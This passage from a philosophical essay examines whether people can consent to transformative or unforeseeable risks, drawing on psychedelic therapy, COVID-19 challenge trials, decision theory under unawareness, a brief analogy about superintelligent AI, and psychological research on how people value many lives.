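Regret rates are poor evidence of whether people understood what they were agreeing to. Most surrogates say they have no regrets, and Busby and Vun concluded that they must therefore have understood what surrogacy would involve. Villiger rejects this inference, although it would help his case. A treatment may change a patient so that she approves of a result she would have refused had she known about it. Jacobs makes the same point about Paul's vampires, none of whom regret their change, which should not reassure a human deciding whether to become one. High regret proves little either. About a fifth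 of women sterilized at 30 or younger later regret it, but some of them may have understood the risk of changing their minds, accepted it and been unlucky. For a risk of extinction, regret rates would be no help at all, because nobody would survive to report regret.

### An ignorance nobody can cure

Villiger's theoretical argument starts from the purpose of the understanding requirement. Doctors once decided what was good for their patients and told them as much as they thought useful. Informed consent took that power away, and doctors now have to explain treatments because they know much more than their patients. But a doctor knows no more than his patient about what a transformative treatment will feel like to her, and he cannot have a duty to convey this because nobody can. He can tell her that the treatment may have effects she is unable to imagine, and she can understand this. On Villiger's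 account, she is able to consent once they have openly discussed her ignorance.

He adds that the stricter view would defeat its own purpose of protecting patients' choices. If patients could never consent to transformative treatments, doctors would presumably have to withhold these treatments, leaving patients with fewer choices.

This argument is partly persuasive. A patient who grasps that an unimaginable outcome is possible understands more, and is better placed to consent, than one who expects an ordinary pill. But the appeal to what doctors can do shows only that the doctor is blameless. A doctor who cannot wake an unconscious patient is also blameless, yet that patient has not consented to anything. The charge of paternalism also does not apply to Jacobs, because he, like Villiger, would let a warned and willing patient have the treatment. They disagree mainly about whether her agreement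 counts as consent.

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published commentaries on Villiger's defence in 2025. *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (Fyfe and Lanphier, 2025) discusses his claim that ignorance need not invalidate a decision, and *Informed Consent and Transformative Experiences in Psychedelic Therapy* (Janhonen, Kähönen and Räsänen, 2025) returns to the dispute over psychedelics. Joona Räsänen has also argued that abortion can be transformative, which might make consent to it less secure than people assume. In *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, Sakr (2025) replies that the law has never required patients to foresee who they will become. It requires a voluntary choice and disclosure of the material clinical risks and reasonable alternatives.

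This describes what courts do, which might be a mistake. Gutmann Koch (2024), for one, thinks the law puts too much weight on disclosure and should require doctors to make sure patients understand the risks. But Sakr argues more convincingly that carrying a pregnancy to term is at least as unpredictable as ending it, and nobody demands special consent for giving birth. If patients couldn't consent without knowing their future selves, they often couldn't consent to any option, and they would still have to do something.

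### How much must she understand?

A woman who has smoked for thirty years might volunteer for psilocybin therapy to help her quit. Whether she can consent depends on how much understanding consent requires, and the main accounts differ widely on this.

Millum and Bromwich (2021) defend the least demanding view in *Informed Consent*. They were responding to studies showing that participants in medical research often have a poor grasp of the risks, or even of the fact that the treatment is experimental. On the standard view, those people did not give valid consent, and much valuable research would be wrongful. Millum and Bromwich hold that the smoker has to understand only that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be permitting. She knows that she would be letting the staff give her a powerful drug and watch over her for some hours, so her consent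 is valid. The staff must still disclose the risks, because withholding them would be a way of controlling her decision. But if they explain everything clearly and she does not take it in, her consent is still valid.

Tom Beauchamp, one of the founders of modern medical ethics, sets a stricter standard: a patient must understand the material facts, meaning those that bear on her decision. Her understanding need not be complete, though in some cases missing a single risk makes it inadequate. The smoker would have to know roughly what happens in a session, what can go wrong, and that her values may change. She should probably also know that other smokers came to regard quitting as a minor result. She can know all of this without being able to imagine any of it. But if what the drug feels like is also a material fact, she does not meet the standard, and Beauchamp's wording leaves that question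 open. Villiger thinks it is enough for her to know that such an experience is possible and that she cannot imagine it.

On Jacobs's account the smoker authorizes the treatment but does not give informed consent, because she cannot work out whether it suits her.

The low standard is hard to accept when the stakes are high. An official might sign an order that could kill everyone in a city and barely grasp what he is permitting, even if his staff explained it plainly. Taylor (2024) argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that ignorance does not make a decision any less a person's own, but that it can undermine their consent, which has stricter requirements. On this view, the official's decision to sign might be entirely his own without amounting to consent.

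Of the three standards, only the strict one clearly supports premise 2, and it does so indirectly. Jacobs wants the smoker to be able to judge whether the result would be good by her own values, and he thinks she would have to imagine it to do so. If she could find out in some other way, she would not need to imagine it.

### Choosing by other people's results

In his other answer, Villiger accepts the strict standard and argues that some patients meet it without imagining the outcome. He agrees with Jacobs in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (Villiger, 2024) that no patient can simulate losing her sense of self. But a severely depressed patient knows well what her present life is like and wants to get out of it, and she can also look at what happened to others.

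He adapts an argument that the philosopher McKinnon made about gender transition. Many trans people know from experience that without transition they will almost certainly be unhappy. Call the value of an unhappy life u and that of a happy one h, and let p be the unknown chance that transition leads to happiness. The expected value of transition is

p × h + (1 − p) × u

which is greater than u whenever p is above zero. A person can therefore choose rationally without knowing p and without imagining her life afterwards. The argument assumes that an unhappy life after transition is no worse than an unhappy life without it.

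Because a treatment can make a patient worse off than before, Villiger adds results from psychedelic trials. One pooled analysis found that 57% of patients responded to the therapy and 45% went into remission. Negative symptoms after the session affected about two of 250 participants at Johns Hopkins University and one of 110 at a laboratory in Switzerland, or 0.9% in each group. Those are small numbers from carefully screened volunteers, as Villiger acknowledges. They also leave out some of what worries Jacobs, since a patient with no negative symptoms might still change for the worse in other ways. Jacobs cites a pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 5% of participants said their values had changed for the worse and 7% said the same of their relationships.

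The argument does not apply to everyone. Paul describes a saxophonist, blind from birth, who could have surgery that would let him see. He has built his music and his life around hearing and touch. His present life is good, so he has much to lose and no bad situation to escape. Villiger thinks smokers may often be in a similar position. If they later regard quitting as one of the least important results, smoking was probably not making them very unhappy, and they had little idea what the therapy would mean for them. He thinks they should try other treatments first.

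### Appreciating a danger

Doctors who assess whether a patient is capable of consenting look for more than knowledge of the facts. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso developed the dominant test of decision-making capacity, which covers four abilities: expressing a choice, understanding the relevant information, reasoning with it, and appreciating it. A patient appreciates the information when she accepts that it applies to her. Someone who can repeat that schizophrenia causes delusions, but is sure that the diagnosis belongs to another patient, understands the information without appreciating it.

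In 1978 a Tennessee court considered whether Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman with gangrene in both feet, was capable of deciding whether to have them amputated. Her doctors wanted to operate to save her life. She was lucid, but she looked at the blackened flesh and insisted that her feet would get better. The judges found her incapable of making the decision, but said they would have respected a choice to keep her feet and probably die if she had shown that she grasped the facts. They did not require her to imagine life without feet or what dying would be like.

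Santa Clara University's *transformative experiences redefining the challenge of informed consent in modern medicine* interprets appreciation more strictly, as knowing how a change would apply to oneself. On that reading, a patient facing a transformative treatment would have to appreciate what it is like to be a different person, which is impossible. Appelbaum and Grisso require much less. Their patient has to believe that something will happen to her, which she can do without knowing how it will feel.

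The case for requiring some feeling is stronger. Jacinta Tan and her colleagues interviewed young women with anorexia nervosa who did well on Appelbaum and Grisso's test. Some knew that they might starve to death and said that this mattered less to them than being thin. The bioethicist Carl Elliott raised a similar worry about severely depressed people who volunteer for research, since they may understand the risks perfectly but not care what happens to them. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (2016) reviews arguments of this kind. If they are right, a person who consents to a risk must be able to care about the outcome, which is a much weaker requirement than feeling horror in proportion to it.

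Judges also speak of appreciation in accident law. A person who sues over an injury may lose if she knew of the danger, appreciated it and accepted it voluntarily. This defence is called assumption of risk, and many American states now treat it as part of comparing each side's fault. In 1929 New York's highest court heard the case of James Murphy, who had broken his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island that threw people off their feet. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected his claim, since Murphy had watched other people fall and stepped on anyway. Cardozo did not ask whether Murphy had pictured a broken kneecap, because a fall was an obvious risk of the ride.

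Cardozo would have seen the case differently if the dangers had been "obscure or unobserved", or so serious that a visitor would assume somebody had taken precautions against them.

### Where patients have help

By definition, nobody has observed an unprecedented catastrophe, whereas Murphy had watched strangers fall over. Most patients have comparable evidence, because their surgeon has usually done the operation before and they can talk to people who have been through it. Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, argue that a patient's autonomy always depends heavily on what other people know, so she does not have to rely on her imagination alone. Even the first patient to undergo a procedure has some of this help. Before Barney Clark received a permanent artificial heart in Utah in 1982, he went to see animals living with one.

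The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had no earlier ignitions to study, only a calculation. Anyone who had to approve the Trinity test would have relied on that calculation much as a patient relies on a surgeon's record, but with fewer ways to check it. The lack of ways to check it is a good reason to doubt the risk estimate, but it has little to do with imagination, since vividly picturing the sky on fire would not have helped General Groves judge how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

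The problem that most troubles Jacobs is often easier for an overseer than for his patients. She already knows that a worldwide famine would be terrible, and no plausible change in people's values would make the survivors glad of it. But in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state breeds and conditions people to enjoy lives that most readers find degrading. An overseer deciding whether to risk such a world would face Jacobs's problem in full, because its inhabitants would say they were happy and she would have to decide whether that mattered.

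Villiger's argument from a bad present is harder to apply to overseers. It works when the worst result is hardly worse than carrying on, but a catastrophe is much worse than almost any situation a government wants to escape. An overseer who does not know p therefore cannot ignore it as McKinnon's chooser can. She also cannot look up the results of trials. Her position is closer to the saxophonist's than to the depressed patient's, with the added problem that most of what she puts at risk belongs to other people.

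Patients can also often reconsider. Caporuscio's patient decides in the following weeks whether to act on what she saw. *Consent in flux*, an article on devices that connect the brain to a computer, discusses people who come to feel that an implant is part of them. It holds that their original consent should not by itself settle whether doctors may later remove the device, though it does not treat that consent as invalid. An overseer can reconsider only before the catastrophe. For her permission to resemble a patient's in this respect, it has to lapse after a fixed time, or whenever someone finds a mistake in the calculation, so that she has to decide again while she can still refuse.

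## Can anyone accept a risk that nobody has thought of?

An overseer who cannot picture the atmosphere burning can still read a physicist's estimate of how likely that is. The estimate does not cover dangers the physicist never thought of. Premise 3 is true of such dangers on any reading of "imagine", and it is hard to see how anyone could agree to them.

### An outcome missing from the list

Being unaware of an outcome is different from being very uncertain about it. A driver who wonders whether a bridge will hold her lorry can estimate the probability, even if only as a wide range, but she has nothing to estimate if the question never occurs to her. Starting from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about unknown unknowns, Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) note that economists usually discuss possibilities people have imagined and neglect those nobody has imagined, which therefore never get a probability.

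Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give the example of a conservationist in Australia who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on digging it up by hand. She considers two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it doesn't. It never occurs to her that the moth might become a pest itself. (Australians really did release such a moth in the 1920s, and it cleared the cactus. Some of their other imported predators did much worse.)

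Suppose she values clearing the cactus at 100, a failed release at −10 and carrying on as before at 0, and thinks the moth has a 90% chance of working. The expected value of releasing it is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−10) = 89

so she should release it. The sum has no place for the pest. Her two probabilities already add up to one, which leaves nothing for a third outcome. She is acting as if she were certain that nothing else could happen, although she has never asked herself whether that is true.

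Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account without further evidence or reflection. Someone can therefore be unaware of a risk because nobody reminded her of it or because nobody had discovered it, and the difference matters a good deal for consent. A colleague could have reminded the conservationist about pests, so her problem was a lack of disclosure. But nobody could have warned the people who bought the first refrigerators cooled with chlorofluorocarbons, around 1930, about the ozone layer, because chemists only worked out the connection in 1974.

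### Adding "something else"

A natural repair is to add a catch-all outcome to the list, labelled "something else". Suppose the conservationist gives it a probability of 0.2 and shrinks the other two in proportion, to 0.72 and 0.08. If c is the value of "something else", releasing the moth is now worth

0.72 × 100 + 0.08 × (−10) + 0.2 × c = 71.2 + 0.2c

This is above zero only if c is above −356. If she sets c at −300, the total is 11.2 and she should release the moth. If she sets it at −400, the total is −8.8 and she should not. She has no grounds for preferring one figure to the other, because she does not know what she is valuing. A smaller probability lowers the threshold, but she still has to judge whether c is above it. At 1% the threshold is −8,811, which may be reassuring about a moth but is much less so about a technology that might kill everyone.

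Carrying on as before could also bring surprises. If both options had the same chance of an equally bad surprise, the two catch-alls would cancel out. The catch-all therefore counts against releasing the moth only if she thinks a new act is more likely than an old one to go wrong in unforeseen ways, or would go wrong more badly. That belief is often reasonable, but she needs an argument for it.

It is easier to estimate the probability of a surprise than how good or bad it will be. Some economists base the probability on how often a person has been surprised before, and statisticians use a similar method to estimate the chance of finding a new species. If a naturalist has trapped 100 moths, and five species appear only once among them, the chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is about 5%. An overseer could likewise count the hazards that past company risk reports had missed.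 That would help her estimate how often surprises come, but not how bad the next one will be.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all describes how people reason in general. To understand "every other way the world might be", a person would need some grasp of all the possibilities, so that she could subtract the ones on her list. Many people also don't know that their list is incomplete, so a catch-all describes a wiser observer's thinking rather than theirs. But they accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever a person suspects she has left out. One of their examples is solar radiation management, a proposed way of limiting climate change, since even its supporters admit that science can't yet predict its effects on a global scale. Anyone who approves it knowing this is in much the same position as Villiger's patient, who knows that her treatment may have effects she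 cannot imagine.

### After the surprise

Economists have also asked how a person should change her probabilities once she discovers a new outcome. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the ratios between her old probabilities should stay the same. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a person who learns that some possibility is false strikes it out and enlarges the rest in proportion. Karni and Vierø do the reverse, adding a possibility and shrinking the rest in proportion. If A and B are two old outcomes that can't both happen, P is her probability before the discovery and P⁺ her probability afterwards, then

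P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

The conservationist followed this rule above. She considered success nine times as likely as failure both before adding the new outcome, at 0.9 and 0.1, and after, at 0.72 and 0.08. She has to get the new outcome's probability of 0.2 from somewhere other than the rule.

The rule looks sensible when a discovery has no bearing on the old question, but Steele and Stefánsson object that discoveries often do. Suppose you see your partner slip into your best friend's house after telling you she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your birthday party, which had not crossed your mind. An affair should now seem less likely relative to a warm friendship, so the ratio between the two probabilities ought to change. Physicists also rightly changed their relative confidence in older claims about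 the speed of light when they first heard of Einstein's theory of special relativity.

Defenders of the rule can split the story into two steps. Thinking of a party first leaves the ratios unchanged, and ordinary learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson call this artificial, because nothing happens to prompt the second step. Karni, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), has since generalized the theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities. That does not obviously help here, because the possibility of a party makes an affair less likely without ruling it out.

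The exception to Karni and Vierø's rule may be the usual case for an overseer. Suppose engineers tell her that a plant has a 90% chance of running safely and a 10% chance of a minor leak, and then somebody finds a serious hazard they had missed. Under the rule, safe running is still nine times as likely as a leak. But she has also learned that the engineers miss things, so she has reason to trust their other figures less.

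### What ants could agree to

Some outcomes might stay off the list however long people worked on it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that this would be true of superintelligent AI, meaning AI whose abilities exceed ours roughly as ours exceed an ant's. He assumes for the sake of argument that it would obey us. He worries that it would have options that nobody had imagined and that human concepts fit badly, so people could not sensibly tell it what to do about them. He can't give an example, because a human would have thought of it, so he writes imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants.

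In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, as any ant would want. They never study disease, and when the colonies start dying, nobody knows why. In the second, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm. Limiting the humans to actions that ants can recognize would prevent this, but it would also rule out the antifungal treatment that could save the colonies. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer points out that if the Council gave up on such questions and maximized the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own view of what is good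 for them.

The same difficulty affects permission. If ants agreed to the killing of anteaters, that would not mean they had agreed to the farms. They could say "do whatever is best for us", but then somebody else would decide what was best.

The analogy is weaker in one important respect, because people can think "we might all die, somehow" and ants presumably can't. An overseer can put "everyone dies" on her list and give it a terrible value without foreseeing how an AI might cause it. She cannot do the same for outcomes like the ants' spaceships, where it is unclear whether the result is good or bad even after somebody has described it.

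Conitzer accepts that many researchers may have a more modest AI in mind, perhaps one that is only much faster than people or much better at engineering. Such an AI might release an organism that killed everybody, which is an outcome anyone can understand. But he suspects that human understanding has limits. His example is quantum physics, which people still lack a good intuitive grasp of after a century. Physicists nevertheless calculate with quantum theory extremely well. They can conceive of what they cannot imagine, so the example does not show that anything is beyond human concepts.

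### Volunteering for the unknown

In 2020 bioethicists had to decide whether volunteers for COVID-19 challenge trials could accept unknown risks. In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers either a candidate vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect all of them, which is much quicker than waiting for them to catch the disease. COVID-19 had no cure, and doctors did not know why it killed a few healthy young people. Paul Duprex, who directed a vaccine research centre in Pittsburgh, asked on Irish radio whether volunteers could be fully informed when researchers had so little information.

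*Pandemic ethics* (Chappell and Singer, 2020) called his assumption far-fetched and held that it is enough for volunteers to understand and accept "whatever known and unknown risks apply" in the current state of knowledge. *Why continuing uncertainties are no reason to postpone challenge trials* (Steel, Buchak and Eyal, 2020) agreed, and said that researchers should treat serious uncertainty as one more thing to tell volunteers. If such uncertainty ruled out consent, hardly anyone could consent to research, since its purpose is to find out what nobody knows.

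In an example from Steel and colleagues, the best guess was that infection killed 0.03% of people in their twenties, but the true figure might have been anywhere from 0.003% to 0.3%. They accepted an upper limit of 1% on the risk of death in research. A pessimist might act as if the worst figure in the range were true, and if the range were wide enough, she would conclude that the trial exceeded the limit. Steel and colleagues thought competent adults could choose how pessimistic to be, as long as their approach was reasonable, but they found pessimism plausible for people who decide on behalf of children or incapacitated adults. Overseers also make most of their decisions on behalf of others.

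Most of this dispute was about uncertainty rather than unawareness, because everyone knew that a volunteer might die and disagreed only about the odds. The long-term effects were closer to a true unknown. *Back to WHAT?*, which opposed the trials, stressed that almost no data existed on them and that even COVID-19 researchers were "deeply ignorant". Patients coined the name "long COVID" in May 2020, so anyone who volunteered in April could have accepted that risk only as part of "something else".

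Arguably she did accept it, because she could limit what she was accepting. The virus had already infected millions of people, and the trial put only her own body at risk. In the conservationist's sum, she could set c at the value of her own death and see whether she still wanted to take part. If she did, she had allowed for every surprise that was no worse than dying. An overseer can try the same thing by setting c at the value of everyone's death. Almost nothing then passes the test unless the probability of a surprise is minute, and the overseer would need good evidence that it was.

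Keren and Lev (2020), in *Uncertainty, error and informed consent to challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines*, found a gap in the case for the trials. A volunteer can allow for what she knows she doesn't know, but not for a belief she doesn't realize is false. If researchers honestly misdescribe a trial, and she would have refused had she known the truth, her consent is invalid even though nobody is to blame. Such mistakes are more likely with a new disease. Keren and Lev therefore think that whoever approves a trial has to ask how likely volunteers are to consent validly, not only whether they could.

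By this test, it matters a great deal whether a person mistakenly thinks her list is complete, because she can allow for omissions only if she knows there may be some. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, thought that one form of lithium in its fuel would contribute almost nothing. It reacted, the explosion was about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, and fallout reached inhabited islands. An official who had approved the test based on the lower figure had not accepted the larger explosion. He would at least have had the chance to accept that risk if the designers had told him they might be wrong about the fuel.

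Britain became the first country to run COVID-19 challenge trials, according to a talk summarized in *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*.

### Radical ignorance

In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024), the philosopher Etye Steinberg considers AI products that change how they operate after people have agreed to use them. Nobody can give informed consent to such a product, because nobody can know beforehand what it will become. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance, and a warning cannot remove it. He notes that people also face it in situations where their consent seems perfectly good. Marriage is a plausible example. He argues that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect the autonomy of the person who gives it.

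Medical research shows what such protection can look like. An independent ethics committee has to approve a trial before it starts, and volunteers can leave whenever they like. Researchers have to tell them about new findings that might change their minds about taking part. In many trials, an independent board also watches the results and can stop the study. Some countries require compensation for injuries. Volunteers still don't know what will happen to them, but their protection doesn't depend entirely on their initial consent.

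Most of these protections work after something has started to go wrong, so they require time to respond. Chemicals used in early refrigerators damaged the ozone layer slowly, and the damage was largely reversible, so governments had time to act and agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out. When a harm is sudden and irreversible, there is no time to respond. The right to withdraw doesn't help someone who has already received a fatal dose, and a monitoring board can only record the harm.

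Compensation fails even sooner. In 1957, a study for the American government estimated that a reactor accident might cause up to $7 billion of property damage. The same year, Congress capped total liability for such an accident at $560 million. The courts would have survived, but they would have had far too little money to distribute. A catastrophe that also destroyed the courts would leave nobody to pay compensation and might leave nobody to claim it.

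Pozen and Levinson (2026) raise a similar doubt about the law in general. They divide legal strategies into those that strengthen consent and those that make allowances when it fails, and they ask whether these are enough to protect vulnerable people. If a harm might destroy the institution itself, the second kind is not available, which leaves only protections that work beforehand.

Steinberg's approach can still help an overseer, but only if the protections come early. She can approve a small trial before a large one, insist that somebody independent can stop it, and refuse to approve any irreversible step until people have had time to look for what they missed. If the AI keeps changing, she can approve the version its makers have tested and require them to seek approval again when it changes. That works only if somebody notices the change while the system can still be switched off.

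## Do people feel less as the number of victims grows?

Overseers usually receive an estimated death toll with the description of any catastrophe that someone has foreseen, such as a dam failure or a virus escape. Anders believed that people soon stop reacting to such numbers, but his evidence was introspection. Psychologists have since tested the idea on thousands of people, using questionnaires, cash, electrodes and a brain scanner, and the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

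### From Hiroshima to Darfur

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton went to Hiroshima in 1962 and interviewed 75 survivors for his book *Death in Life* (1968). Many told him that they saw the dead and dying all around them and understood what they were seeing, but quickly stopped feeling anything. Lifton called the lasting form of this state psychic numbing. He thought the loss of feeling had protected them, because feeling the full horror might have left them unable to act or stay sane. He later applied the term to people who had not witnessed such deaths, including the planners of nuclear war and the public that lived with their plans.

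The psychologist Paul Slovic adopted the term but shifted its meaning. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, asked why people who go to great lengths to rescue one victim become indifferent to someone who is "one of many" in a much greater problem. His subject was genocide, and the current example at the time was Darfur, in western Sudan. Slovic (2009), in *Can International Law Stop Genocide When Our Moral Intuitions Fail Us*, rejects the explanations that people are simply callous or care only about victims who live nearby or look like them, because people gave generously after the December 2004 tsunami in South Asia.

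Slovic uses "psychic numbing" to mean that people's feelings don't grow with the number of victims, or that they weaken as the number rises. Lifton used the term for survivors who shut off a feeling that threatened to overwhelm them, but the newspaper readers Slovic describes may never have felt much to begin with.

### Three curves

If every life counts equally, saving n people is worth n times as much as saving one, so a graph of value against lives saved is a straight line. Psychologists have proposed three curves that might describe how people value lives instead.

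On the first curve, value keeps rising but ever more slowly, much as a second lamp brightens a room less than the first did. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of saving n people is √n. Saving 100 people is then worth only ten times as much as saving one. The same curve makes one life worth less when more people are in danger. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, ask readers to imagine a woman whom a donation could save, first when she is the only person at risk and then when 87 others are at risk too. Saving her when she is alone is worth √1 − √0 = 1. Saving her when she is one of 88 is worth

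√88 − √87 ≈ 0.053

or about a nineteenth as much, although she is the same woman. Psychologists call this psychophysical numbing: people value a fixed number of saved lives less when more lives are at risk.

On the second curve, value is highest for one victim and falls as the number grows, so two victims matter less than one. On the third, an inverted U, value rises while the number of victims is small and falls when it is large.

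An overseer who follows the first curve underrates large catastrophes, but she would still give up more to prevent a large one than a small one. If she follows either of the other two, she would sometimes give up less to prevent the larger catastrophe, and then it would be hard to say that she had grasped its size at all.

### The founding experiments

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) coined the term psychophysical numbing in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. In one study, people judged an aid programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees more beneficial when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In another, participants imagined having $10 million to give to medical research and named the fewest lives a treatment would have to save to deserve the money. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 for one that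 threatened 290,000, which works out at about $1,111 a life for the rarer disease and $100 for the more common one. The difference in how many people are threatened hardly makes each life worth a tenth as much, though one might reasonably expect a treatment for a common disease to save more people.

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each in one-dollar bills to fill in a survey, then handed each of them a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and included her photograph. Others gave statistics, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics. The tendency to give more to a particular person than to victims described by statistics is called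 the identifiable-victim effect.

Small and her colleagues then tried to correct this. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to numbers. Gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts to the millions hardly changed, at $1.26. Small and her colleagues wrote that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness". In a later study, adding the statistics to Rokia's letter cut her gifts from $2.38 to $1.43. In another, some people did calculations before reading the letter, such as working out how far an object moves in 360 seconds at five feet a minute. They gave Rokia much less than people who had first described their feelings, but gave no more to the millions.

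They attributed all this to sympathy, but their measurements of sympathy were less clear. In the first study, they asked people how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt, and the answers did not differ significantly between those asked to help Rokia and those asked to help the millions. Their best evidence was that feelings and donations were more closely correlated for Rokia.

Västfjäll and colleagues claimed that compassion may start to fade with the second victim. In one study, Swedish students could donate some of the 70 kronor they had just earned. They gave an average of 24.5 kronor when they read about one child and 21.5 when they read about two. In a further study, 107 students saw one, two or eight children while electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscle that people use to smile. Donations fell from 24.9 kronor to 23.4 and then to 21.3, and muscle activity also fell, mostly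 between one child and two. But when other students read that eight children were a family and saw them together in one photograph, they offered 32.1 kronor, about as much as for a single child, compared with only 20 for eight unrelated children.

Another of these experiments comes closest to an overseer's work. Västfjäll and his colleagues told 559 students in Oregon to imagine sitting on a civil defence committee when a train carrying a toxic chemical has derailed. Plan A has equal chances of costing 60 lives or 40, and Plan B has equal chances of costing 150 lives or none. The expected losses are

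Plan A: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 lives

Plan B: 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 0 = 75 lives

About half the students chose Plan B, many of them because it might result in no deaths. Other students read that the good outcome of Plan B would kill one man, a chemical engineer named John Davis, and saw his picture. His death raised the expected number of deaths only from 75 to 75.5, but the share choosing Plan B dropped to 34%. "One specific death made it seem all too real," a participant explained. When the good outcome would kill three named engineers, 40% chose Plan B, though the rise from 34% could easily have been chance.

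Västfjäll and his colleagues proposed the inverted U as a general description of how people value lives. That was a long extrapolation from these results, since they had asked for donations to at most eight children and real gifts fell by about three kronor.

### What other researchers found

In *Numbing or sensitization*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two studies on psychophysical numbing in five rounds, with 4,799 British and American participants in all. Two rounds reproduced the result of the second study. In the other three, which repeated the first study, people preferred to save 4,500 lives out of the larger group, the opposite of the original finding. Neither effect was small. Ziano and his colleagues suspect that much depends on procedure, such as whether people judge two programmes side by side or one at a time.

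The identifiable-victim effect has replicated less well. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiments with Rokia (Maier and colleagues, 2024) and marks it as failed, with a measured effect of zero to three decimal places. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a well-known Israeli study in which people had offered more to one sick child with a name and a face than to eight. The replication had 2,003 participants, compared with about 120 in the original. Neither the number of children nor the names and faces made a detectable difference to what people offered or to how much distress and sympathy they reported. The paper also cites a pooled analysis of 41 earlier results, in which the average effect was tiny and the largest study, with 12,802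 people, found practically no effect.

Majumder's participants gave away five imaginary dollars, whereas Small's had real money. A defender of the effect could cite this difference, but the original Israeli study also asked about imaginary money.

Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) report five studies with 7,996 people in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*. Adding a child's photograph and story changed what people said they felt, but it did not make them offer more. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory in earlier research, including Västfjäll's own, that feeling drives giving.

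The evidence supports narrower claims than the original ones, but they are still important. Many studies have found scope insensitivity, the failure of valuations to rise in proportion to the size of a harm or benefit. Psychophysical numbing appears under some procedures and reverses under others. It is doubtful that a face and a name generally make people give more, and the claim that concern starts to fall with the second victim rests on small samples that larger ones have often failed to confirm. Slovic's example of the tsunami shows that people sometimes respond generously to very large numbers of victims. Västfjäll and his colleagues reply that disasters of that kind are sudden and receive days of vivid coverage, and that the more than $4 billion Americans gave after Hurricane Katrina was a small fraction of the damage, which exceeded $250 billion.

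### Twenty-five people in a scanner

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, looked for the three curves in brain activity. They scanned 25 people in Britain in 2019. Each participant read 200 headlines drawn from real events, each giving the number of people in danger, the country and the cause. Two seconds later, the word "ALIVE" or "DEAD" appeared. For comparison, the researchers mixed in 100 headlines about lottery credits that the participant might lose.

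When more credits were at risk, activity rose in several parts of the brain. When more British lives were at risk, activity did not rise anywhere and fell in many places, including a region behind the right ear that helps people take another person's point of view. This fall matches the second curve, the collapse. For lives abroad, the response was mostly an inverted U: low for one person, higher for groups of 2 to 500, and low again for more than 500. The researchers tested for that shape after seeing it in their graphs, although earlier writers had predicted it.

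Two other results from the same experiment are evidence against the conclusion that people feel less as more of their compatriots face death. When participants learned whether the people had lived or died, the difference between the responses to survival and to death grew with the number of victims in all three brain regions the researchers had chosen in advance. When participants rated the headlines afterwards, they said that headlines with more people in them made them feel worse. A weaker signal when someone reads a large number may mean that they feel less, or only that they are not picturing anybody in particular, and the scan cannot show which.

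The same 25 people also did a spending task. Each imagined being a government minister with up to £100,000 for each of 12 projects to save people from floods. For projects in Britain they allotted these averages:

| People saved | Spending per person | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | £2,972 | £14,860 |
| 32 | £721 | about £23,100 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | about £76,100 |

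Total spending rose just under sixfold while the number of people rose more than ten thousandfold, which follows the first curve. Participants' spending kept rising with the number of people even where their brain responses had fallen, so whatever the scanner measured did not determine how much they spent.

The £100,000 cap exaggerates the flattening, because at £13,175 a life, 10,812 lives would have cost about £142 million. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler reply that the flattening starts well below the cap. A minister who valued lives equally would have spent about £66,000 on five people, but the average was under £15,000. They add that only two or three participants gave the full £100,000 to any of the three smallest groups.

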